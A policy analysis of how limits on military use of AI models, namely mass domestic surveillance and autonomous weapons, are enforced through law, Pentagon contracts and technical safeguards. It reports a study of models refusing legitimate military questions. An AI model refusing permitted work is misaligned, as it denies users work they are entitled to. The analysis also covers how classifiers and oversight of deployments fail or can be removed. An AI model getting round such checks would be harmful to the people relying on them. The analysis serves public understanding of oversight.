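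The attorneys general are an outside enforcer, which Anthropic's structure lacks. It is unclear whether their conditions cover military use. A contract that lets the Pentagon analyze commercially purchased records might be a safety question, as a model that helps build a biological weapon plainly is, or it might be an ordinary business decision about a lawful customer. OpenAI signed its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon while the conditions were in force, and neither attorney general is publicly known to have intervened.

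The conditions may also change. A critic of the structure told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the conditions made a public offering difficult. OpenAI's board has also once failed to enforce a decision that nearly all the staff opposed, despite its undisputed legal authority. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

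Google, Microsoft and Meta are ordinary corporations with no such trust or foundation, so their pledges depend on management and shareholder votes.

### When breaking a pledge becomes deception

A company that makes a promise while secretly doing the opposite may break the law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against deceptive business practices. The FTC looks for a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and would affect their choices. For example, a developer's website might say that no customer may use its model for mass domestic surveillance, and people might subscribe partly for that reason. If the developer has already signed a contract that permits the surveillance, the statement is false and the FTC could pursue the developer.

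Private citizens can't sue under section 5, so enforcement depends on the FTC, whose commissioners the president appoints. In a case like Anthropic's, a federal agency would have to punish a company for giving the Pentagon what the administration had demanded. State attorneys general are more plausible enforcers because states have their own consumer-protection laws. California also lets private plaintiffs sue if they have lost money or property, though a subscriber would struggle to show much loss from an intelligence agency's use of the same model.

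Investors have a stronger claim. Because Anthropic sold shares to the public, buyers can sue over a material falsehood in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they must show intent or recklessness and that the falsehood caused them a loss. Vague promises rarely count as material falsehoods. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated its published ethics code, because the court considered such codes aspirational. A suit over a promise to develop AI responsibly would probably fail for the same reason. Amodei's February statement that the two contested uses had never been part of the company's Pentagon contracts is more specific, and a court could check it against those contracts.

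Neither body of law requires a company to keep a promise about the future. If Anthropic announced tomorrow that it would permit autonomous weapons, its old pledge would count as a lie only if someone could show that the company never meant it. The FTC has recognized a narrow exception for personal data. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, an education company, with unfairly applying a looser privacy policy to information it had collected under a stricter one. That reasoning might protect users' old chatbot conversations if the developer later offered them to an agency, but it wouldn't stop the developer from selling the agency a model.

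Dropping a pledge quietly is riskier for a company than dropping it openly, because some customers may continue to rely on the old promise. Even so, no regulator or investor appears to have sued an AI company over a military-use pledge. The realistic effect of these laws is to make a company announce its reversal, which at least gives employees and legislators a chance to respond.

### The safety-framework laws

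California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some voluntary commitments into legal duties. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says the law makes developers legally accountable for their own commitments, but that transparency alone is insufficient.

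These commitments concern "catastrophic risk", which California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines narrowly. A model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

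The text then excludes "Lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not treat a lawful American strike as a catastrophic risk. Without that exclusion, a fully autonomous weapon that killed civilians might have come under the clause on unsupervised conduct. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the exclusion among the amendments to the bill. It covers only lawful federal activity, so an unlawful strike or a foreign army's weapon could still fall within the definition of catastrophic risk. But a developer would have to judge the legality of an operation that it probably couldn't see.

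The law would not cover mass surveillance even without the exclusion, because compiling a file on every American is not a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, and it needn't physically injure anyone.

SB 53's disclosure rules come closer to addressing military use. When a company deploys a new frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use", according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin (2025). This includes a usage policy for all customers, but probably not an exception negotiated with one government agency. A company could therefore comply with the law while publishing a ban on surveillance that its Pentagon contract had waived.

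The law also lets companies change their frameworks without the state's approval, as long as they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company could try to bind itself by adding its military red lines to the framework. The attorney general might then be able to penalize a breach, although a court could decide that the promise had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Even then, a $1 million penalty is small beside a $200 million agreement, and the company could amend the framework before breaking the promise.

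New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage and had no express exclusion for federal activity. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act largely adopts California's definitions, so it probably includes the federal exclusion as well. Both versions address weapons of mass destruction and dangerous autonomous conduct, but not the surveillance of Americans.

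According to Latham & Watkins, another law firm, SB 53 protects some employees who tell the attorney general or federal regulators about substantial dangers to public safety or violations of the act. But the protection covers only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An account manager who discovered that an agency was using Claude to profile Americans would have to rely on older whistleblower laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct and might not help if the profiling were lawful.

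### What employees achieved in 2026

Employees can object without a statute. During the February standoff, staff at Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses. By February 27, the day of the Pentagon's deadline, more than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said respected similar limits. A few days later, after widespread criticism, the company added more explicit language on domestic surveillance. The staff may have contributed to that revision, but customers and outside experts were also complaining.

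Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on March 7. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization had deserved more deliberation. Her resignation drew attention to the speed of the decision, but OpenAI kept the agreement.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a court brief that March. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that developers' own restrictions were an important safeguard while the law had none. Nolan reports that the district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment. It's hard to tell whether the brief affected the result. The ruling protects Anthropic's freedom to refuse but doesn't oblige Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to keep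 refusing.

In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to reject classified military work, and Google went ahead with a classified agreement within days. The 2018 protest against Project Maven, which succeeded, had far more support. The 2026 signatories were roughly 0.3 percent of the approximately 190,000 people employed by Alphabet, Google's parent. Google's competitors had also accepted military work by then, which made the threat to leave for a more scrupulous employer less convincing.

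OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 because almost all of them threatened to quit and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Anthropic's employees might have similar leverage if the founders abandoned the red lines, since many of them could easily find work elsewhere and the public listing will make their shares easier to sell. But they would have to know about the change, and most of them have no access to classified contracts.

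## Writing the limit into a government contract

A pledge binds the Pentagon only as far as the Pentagon agrees to it in a contract, and the contract can be much narrower than the company's public promise. In 2026, Anthropic wanted a clause prohibiting certain uses even if the law allows them, while the Pentagon wanted one permitting any lawful use. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's clause with qualifications, most of which refer back to the law or to the Pentagon's own policy.

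The main difference is who can change the limit after both sides have signed. A flat prohibition stays in place until the company agrees to change it. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the limit changes whenever Congress, a court or the president changes the rules, without the company's consent. OpenAI's version is somewhere in between, and placing it more exactly takes a close reading.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

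From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov under an addendum to Anthropic's usage policy. The addendum dropped some civilian rules but kept broad restrictions that would have ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The Pentagon apparently did not object at the time. While those rules were in force, one of its agencies granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The dispute began that fall, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff commercial models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of every version of Claude, and Anthropic eventually agreed, with two exceptions.

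Anthropic's final position was therefore to accept a clause allowing any lawful use, with two absolute prohibitions. It was not asking to approve individual operations, and the contract would have given it no grounds to object to a lawful cyberattack or a lawful strike that an officer had ordered.

The court recorded practical reasons for both exceptions. Anthropic thought that Claude, if used for mass surveillance, might accidentally break civil-liberties laws by retrieving far more than anyone had asked for. It also thought that Claude couldn't reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. Better models could remove both objections. Amodei also objected that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, which better models wouldn't change. But the weapons restriction was always meant to be provisional. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national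 defense, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

A flat prohibition doesn't depend on the law, but it still depends on how its terms are defined. "Mass" has no numerical threshold. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Anthropic's restriction might not cover a drone that picks and attacks its own targets while a supervisor watches several such drones on a screen and can abort an attack, because a human is still involved. The Pentagon classifies this drone as an autonomous weapon.

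Such drones may already exist. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission under a supervisor. The company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that, in practice, an operator made the final decision on each target. The same drone could fall on either side of the line depending on how its users ran it.

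The Pentagon offered Anthropic new wording the night before Amodei's refusal. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the language was "framed as compromise" but came with legalese that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will". This is one party's description of a draft, but it identifies a real drafting technique, in which a contract states a prohibition and then makes it depend on rules that the customer controls.

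### Any lawful use

In the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by July 8). It also told staff to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and Anthropic's restrictions were in a usage policy of this kind.

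The case for the clause is that an elected government, unlike a supplier, answers for its military decisions. This argument is most persuasive where legislators have considered a use and set rules for it, which they mostly haven't done for military AI. Congress has not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). For the two contested uses, "lawful" therefore often means only that nobody has forbidden them yet.

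The clause excludes uses that violate the law of war, such as using a model to plan a deliberate attack on civilians. But the law of war already forbids such an attack, and government lawyers make the first judgment about whether a use is lawful. Defense One (2026) interpreted the order to mean that uses of AI need only meet the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, not a higher standard specific to AI.

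A contract that requires only "lawful" use may also not require compliance with Pentagon policy. A directive binds people inside the department, who can be disciplined for ignoring it, but a company whose contract mentions only the law would have trouble arguing that violating an internal directive breached the contract. The January strategy made such directives easier to bypass. Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements, and he told the department's AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* took the order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

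How much an any-lawful-use clause restricts the government therefore depends on the rules behind it. The most important of these are a Pentagon directive for weapons, and statutes, court decisions and executive orders for surveillance.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 does not keep a human in charge of every lethal decision, though people often cite it as if it did. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The directive, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, sets out how to design, test and approve them.

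The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is not. Even this distinction can be hard to apply. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent against a formation that scatters before the drones arrive, which raises the question of whether they may then hunt for the individual tanks.

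The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for both kinds of weapon. US officials have deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible, and explained in an August 2018 government paper that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgment is not the same as manual control. For example, a commander might study a valley, conclude that only enemy armor is there, and release a drone to find and destroy tanks for the next hour. Nobody would approve the individual strikes, but the commander may still have exercised the judgment the directive requires by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

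The directive's other requirements are more concrete. Weapons must go through rigorous testing in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They must stay within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or request further instructions. Three senior officials must also approve new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. These officials check the testing, the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, and the legal review.

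Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers under the directive, but it's unclear whether this requirement would also cover a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board.

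The directive doesn't apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons. The last exclusion probably covers a language model that reads intelligence reports and gives a commander a ranked list of targets, even though its list may determine what gets bombed. Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that plan and execute several steps would fit.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon. Just Security concludes from the directive that the armed forces don't currently authorize offensive fully autonomous weapons, but adds that the Pentagon has never said so directly.

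### The revision due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the order also requires an annual review to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. This leaves open whether the new version should be stricter or looser. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the annual reviews are meant to keep pace with advancing AI.

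Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later with concerns about the revision. He had not seen the text, but he asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the changes sped up fielding, compressed testing or made commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that officials were hurrying to meet the deadline.

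The deadline was September 3, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may be late or may have finished a new version without publishing it. A statute requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some members of Congress should learn of a revision before the public does. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 text is the best guide to current policy.

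The Pentagon has continued to build up its autonomous forces in the meantime. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo, obtained by Vincent, in which officials planned to name the first permanent commander of a new drone warfare headquarters by January 7. They aim to bring the headquarters to initial operating capability by October 2027. Most drones under the command needn't be fully autonomous, and the plan doesn't show that any will run on a language model. But because of this buildup, the wording of the revised directive could soon affect many more weapons.

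### What surveillance law leaves open

US surveillance law mostly regulates how the government obtains information and puts far fewer limits on what analysts do with it afterward. This mattered less when a person had to read each record, because there were never enough people to read them all.

Purchased data is the clearest gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location history. The court didn't decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar records from a data broker. Agencies have taken the view that they don't need one, although Amodei notes that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy concerns. A single record might show only that a phone was near a clinic at 10 a.m., but a model that links it with a thousand others can identify the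 phone's owner, where they sleep and which meetings they attend.

Foreign-intelligence collection leaves a different gap. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires a court order before the government can wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence. Executive Order 12333 governs most collection abroad. When agencies intercept a foreigner's messages, they also acquire any exchanged with Americans. Under section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, agencies collected such messages without individual warrants and later searched them for particular Americans. The court that oversees FISA approved procedures for these searches, but a federal judge in New York held, in a decision unsealed in January 2025, that the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for them.

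Some of these rules are also easy to change. A president can amend Executive Order 12333 without Congress, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives on handling the data.

### OpenAI's words on weapons

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026 and published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) begins with red lines as unqualified as Anthropic's. One prohibits using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract language further down the page is considerably narrower.

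The published text of OpenAI's contract starts by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided the use is consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon decides what its operations require, so that condition gives OpenAI little protection. The safety and oversight protocols might give it more, but the text doesn't name any.

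The next sentence bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons. The word "independently" is not in the red line. It probably exempts any arrangement in which a person approves the model's decisions, even if that person spends five seconds on each. It might also exempt a chain of machines. If OpenAI's model selects a truck from a video feed and passes the coordinates to a drone whose own software decides when to fire, the Pentagon could argue that the model only provided input to the drone.

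The prohibition also applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This condition removes most of the remaining restriction. If no rule requires human control over a weapon, the sentence doesn't forbid the model to direct it. The Congressional Research Service explains that the main policy on the subject requires human judgment, which is not the same as control. Read literally, the prohibition might therefore not apply to a properly approved autonomous weapon.

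The limit probably does prohibit some uses, however. If the Pentagon has approved a weapon only for semi-autonomous use, an operator must keep control over the choice of targets, and commanders can't switch the weapon to autonomous use without further approval. Letting OpenAI's model choose the weapon's targets would violate the contract as well as the directive, but here the contract only repeats a rule the Pentagon already has.

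OpenAI's clause on other high-stakes decisions works the same way. The model may not take over decisions that require a human's approval "under the same authorities". If no authority requires approval, the clause doesn't add that requirement. The last sentence on weapons cites Directive 3000.09 for the duty to verify, validate and test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. That duty is useful, but it implies that the Pentagon may put AI in such systems.

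OpenAI was confident that its models could not be used to power autonomous weapons, partly because it would run them only in the cloud and keep its own technical safeguards. These protections are separate from the contract language, which would not justify that confidence on its own.

### OpenAI's words on surveillance

The February text has a similar weakness on surveillance. It requires the Pentagon to handle private information in accordance with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other authorities, all of which bind the Pentagon anyway. It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" (U.S. persons are, roughly, citizens and permanent residents), but almost any rule would count as a constraint. An agency could track every phone in Ohio and say its monitoring was constrained because analysts had to enter a case number and delete the results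 after 90 days. It could also say that records for sale to any advertiser are not "private". The text bars domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law", which again forbids only what the law already forbids.

On March 2, after criticism, OpenAI published two additional provisions. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. In the second, the department accepts that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through purchased "personal or identifiable information". The provisions are a real improvement because they address the gap that Amodei had complained about and drop the word "unconstrained". In one respect they go further than Anthropic's restriction, because the surveillance need not be "mass", so tracking one journalist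 with purchased data would violate them.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for disputes. If an analyst searches foreign messages for an arms shipment and the model processes 5,000 messages from Americans in the search, the Pentagon can fairly say it didn't set out to monitor them. A harder case is a program that scans the purchased records of every American to find a few foreign spies. The scanning is deliberate, but the Pentagon could say it means to watch only the spies. A data broker might also replace names with code numbers, which would start an argument over whether the records are "identifiable". The Pentagon would have a hard time winning that argument if a model could work out the names.

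The first provision also opens with the phrase "Consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI could read this as a statement that the ban agrees with the law, while the Pentagon could read it as limiting the ban to surveillance that the law already prohibits. The mention of purchased data supports OpenAI's reading, because buying such data is generally legal and the sentence would prohibit very little under the Pentagon's reading.

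According to OpenAI, the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use the services without a new agreement. The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Pentagon and intercepts foreign communications. Its exclusion may be the strongest limit on surveillance in the arrangement, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions or on what the law allows, and OpenAI could decline to sign a new agreement.

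However, the exclusion restricts who may use the model, not where the data comes from, so the NSA might pass intercepted messages to a military command that is allowed to use the model. It's also unclear whether "intelligence agencies" includes the intelligence staff of that command. The exclusion appears in OpenAI's description of what the department affirmed, not in the new contract language that OpenAI quotes, so it may be a term elsewhere in the contract or an assurance that would be harder to enforce.

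OpenAI says the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, while Amodei says some of it is currently legal. Both may be right if the Pentagon doesn't count analyzing purchased records as surveillance. So the March wording on purchased data matters more than a general statement that both sides oppose surveillance.

### Does the contract freeze today's rules?

OpenAI anticipated the objection that the government could change the rules. It said the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to meet current standards even if the rules later changed. The published contract language mostly doesn't support this.

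Only one of the contract's references, to Directive 3000.09, has a date that fixes a version. The contract cites it as "dtd 25 January 2023", so OpenAI has a good argument that later revisions of the directive don't apply. But that citation is in the sentence on testing. The sentence on directing autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, which most naturally means the policy in force when the Pentagon uses the model.

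The surveillance provisions refer to "applicable" laws and directives, which would also normally mean those that apply at the time. The years in the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) are part of the titles and don't fix a version of either law. Congress has amended FISA many times without changing the year in its title. The single dated reference may even hurt OpenAI's case, since a court could infer that the parties knew how to fix a version and chose to do it only once.

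OpenAI published only what it called "the relevant language", so a freezing clause could exist elsewhere in the contract. The parties could easily have written one by adding "as in effect on February 27, 2026" after each reference. OpenAI's public explanation might help show what the company understood the words to mean, but a court would look first at the words, and the Pentagon may not have shared that understanding.

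Freezing the 2023 directive in a contract would limit weapons less than it seems, because the directive already allows autonomous weapons that pass its tests and reviews. Freezing matters less for the March provision on purchased data, which contains its own prohibition. If Congress next year expressly authorized the Pentagon to analyze every American's location records, OpenAI could still point to the words "deliberate tracking", though the Pentagon would respond by citing the phrase "consistent with applicable laws".

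### Three cases under the three clauses

Three specific uses make the differences easier to see. In the first, a military command buys location records for ten million phones in the United States and asks a model to work out where each owner lives, works and worships. In the second, the Pentagon issues a looser directive that lets commanders release drones to attack any armored vehicle in a zone, and a model selects the targets without human approval. In the third, analysts have a model search a huge store of messages that agencies intercepted from foreigners abroad, many of them to or from Americans. The table covers only the contract language, not technical safeguards.

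| Case | Flat prohibition (Anthropic) | Any lawful use (January strategy) | Qualified permission (OpenAI, with the March additions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased location data on Americans | Prohibited | Permitted if the purchase and analysis are lawful | Probably prohibited; the February text alone would probably have permitted it |
| Drone that selects targets under a looser directive | Prohibited, unless a supervisor who can abort keeps it from being "fully" autonomous | Permitted within the law of war | Probably permitted after testing |
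| Bulk search of foreign-intelligence messages | Permitted for foreign intelligence; prohibited if it becomes mass surveillance of Americans | Permitted if analysts follow the search rules | Closed to the NSA; otherwise permitted unless analysts deliberately monitor Americans |

In the location case, the words added to OpenAI's clause give it nearly the same effect as Anthropic's restriction, even though Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI accepted them. If the command tracked only a dozen Americans, OpenAI's clause would prohibit it, but Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would probably allow it.

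In the drone case, the looser directive does not affect Anthropic's clause. OpenAI's prohibition applies only if human control over the weapon is required, and the looser directive could remove the last policy that requires it. If OpenAI is right that its contract freezes the 2023 directive in place, the Pentagon would have to put the drone through that directive's testing and approval process, but could still field it if the officials approved. The model would also have to communicate with the drone from the cloud, which is a practical obstacle rather than a contractual one.

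The message search is the hardest to classify because its purpose can change while the data and software stay the same. A search for signs that a foreign army is preparing to attack is ordinary foreign intelligence, which all three clauses permit, though OpenAI's excludes the NSA. If an analyst then asks the same model to list every American in the stored messages who opposes a war, Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses would probably forbid it. Under an any-lawful-use clause, whether the request is allowed would depend on the search rules and the First and Fourth Amendments, and the government's own lawyers would decide first.

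## Building the limit into the model and its deployment

Under any of these contracts, the people using the model decide first whether a use is allowed, and the company may never hear about it. A company can rely less on their judgment by building a safety stack, the set of technical safeguards around a deployed model. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, run software that checks its inputs and outputs, keep the model on computers the company controls, decide when to update it, and have its own staff work alongside the users.

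Safeguards built into the model or its deployment can stop some forbidden uses outright, which a contract can't. But most of them respond to the content of a request, while both disputed limits depend on facts outside it, such as whether anyone approves a strike or whose phone records an analyst has loaded.

### Refusals learned in training

Developers can train a model to decline certain requests by giving it examples of them. This works best when a request is dangerous whoever makes it. For example, the model needs no information about the user to refuse instructions for making a nerve agent. The training also applies wherever the model is deployed, including on a closed military network that the developer can't see.

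For an army, though, a question's topic is a poor guide to whether a model should refuse it. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that soldiers might legitimately ask but a model might treat as unsafe. Among 31 public models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7 percent, and GPT-5 Nano the fewest, at 1.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 39.2 percent, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite flatly refused 98.2 percent.

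The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if ordinary ones look unsuitable. They also chose questions that were likely to draw refusals, so the refusal rates are weak evidence of how the models would handle routine staff work. Even so, the results suggest that the models refused largely because of subjects such as violence and weapons, which an army can't avoid.

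A developer that sells to an army has to loosen its model's refusals, and it needs to keep control of the training to decide how far. The customer can retrain the model if it gets the weights, and it can ask the developer for a more compliant version even if it doesn't.

### Classifiers and rare events

A classifier is a separate model that labels each request or answer, for example as acceptable or suspicious. The company can set it to block what it flags or only to record it. The company can also adjust it without retraining the main model, but so can whoever runs the deployment. In tests by FitzGerald and colleagues, some Claude models returned blank answers. The researchers attributed the blank answers to checks of this kind and noted that such checks are much easier to remove than trained behavior.

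Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when forbidden requests are rare. In a hypothetical example, a military command sends a model 1,000,000 requests in a month, 100 of them forbidden. A classifier catches 95 percent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest.

| Hypothetical requests | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 95 | 5 | 100 |
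| Permitted | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| All | about 5,095 | about 994,905 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 2 percent of flagged requests are actually forbidden, because permitted requests outnumber forbidden ones by about 10,000 to one. For that share to reach half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 10,500.

If the classifier blocks everything it flags, 1 in 200 legitimate requests fails. A headquarters that sends 40 requests during an operation would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were spread evenly across requests. But requests about violence look the most suspicious, so combat units would probably have more requests wrongly blocked than accountants would. The harm could also be much greater than the few minutes lost when a budget summary is blocked, because blocking a question about where friendly troops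 are before an airstrike could get people killed.

If the classifier only records flags and doesn't block requests, the soldiers get their answers, but so do the people making forbidden requests. Somebody then has to review the flags, which at ten minutes each would take about 850 hours, or a month's work for five people with security clearances. A reviewer would see about 53 false alarms for every forbidden request and might easily start dismissing all the flags.

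A second, slower check could help a lot. If it kept 95 percent of the correct flags and cleared 99 percent of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 90 correct flags and 50 false ones. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but they may well make the same ones because both lack the same information.

### Why purpose is hard to detect

The information a model most often lacks is the purpose of a request. Suppose an officer uploads drone images and asks a model to rank the vehicles by how likely they are to be carrying missiles. The companies accept this use if the officer studies the list and chooses a target, but not if software passes the top entry straight to an armed drone. The model receives the same images and words in both cases.

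Surveillance requests can be just as ambiguous. An analyst who asks which phones regularly spend the night at the same address might be looking for a foreign spy ring or compiling files on a city's residents. Amodei made this argument in a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in early March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he wrote that a model lacks the information to tell whether a human is in the loop, whether the data comes from Americans or foreigners, and whether a customer supplied it with consent or somebody bought it "in sketchier ways".

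Context can reduce the uncertainty. A program that builds files on millions of Americans would probably generate millions of similar requests, which are easier to notice than a single one. A developer could also require the customer to register each application, with its purpose, its data sources and any connection to a weapon. However, the technical safeguard would then depend on the customer's honesty, much as a contract does, and secrecy rules may keep the most important entries from the developer.

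### Hosting, updates and staff

Cloud-only hosting prevents uses that require the model to run on local hardware. A drone that must keep working while an enemy jams its radio needs its software on board, and a customer that never receives the weights can't install them. Hosting the model also lets the developer run its own classifiers and suspend accounts. But the model's answers still leave the cloud, so a commander elsewhere can act on a target list it produces.

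A developer can enforce a limit through cloud hosting only if it runs the service itself or has firm rights against whoever does. Claude ran on Amazon's cloud when the Pentagon used it through Palantir, yet Anthropic couldn't reach it there. According to AIChief's summary of a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, Anthropic loses all access once a contractor runs Claude on a government network cut off from outside connections.

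Control over updates determines whether the safeguards can keep up with new uses. A developer that learns of a new kind of surveillance request can adjust a classifier or retrain the model, but it can't undo what users have already done. It also needs access to deliver the update, which the government can deny on a closed network. To a commander, a developer's freedom to update is a risk, because an updated model may behave differently in an operation from the version that passed testing.

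Company staff with security clearances can notice things that no classifier can detect, such as whether an officer examines each target or approves the whole list in a minute. They can object, or refuse to help connect the model to a weapon. But a few engineers can't monitor a million requests, and they have no authority over a commander.

Company engineers may also have conflicting duties. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an amendment to OpenAI's contract under which company engineers help government staff set up and use the system, including in "warfighting support settings" at combatant commands. Their main job is to make the system useful, and stopping a use would often conflict with that job. To enforce a limit through these engineers, the company would have to choose them, secure their access and give them the power to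 pause a deployment.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic relied on

OpenAI presented its February agreement as combining all these safeguards. It wrote that it kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, would not supply models without safety training, and would deploy only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" (hardware in the field). It said this architecture, including classifiers it could run and update, would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines.

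"Verify" overstates what classifiers can do. They might show that a user had asked for a file on a named American, but not that someone had reviewed a target before a strike, because the review happens outside the model. OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment, but a connected weapon could receive its targets from a model in the cloud.

The safeguards were also unfinished when OpenAI made the claim. According to The Decoder, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national-security policy, said days later that their terms "are still being negotiated". The Decoder also reported that the parties had three months to settle matters including the technical mechanisms.

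The released contract papers don't show what the parties settled. The amendment of February 27 includes a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted the whole section. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on their classified deployments, which might include one.

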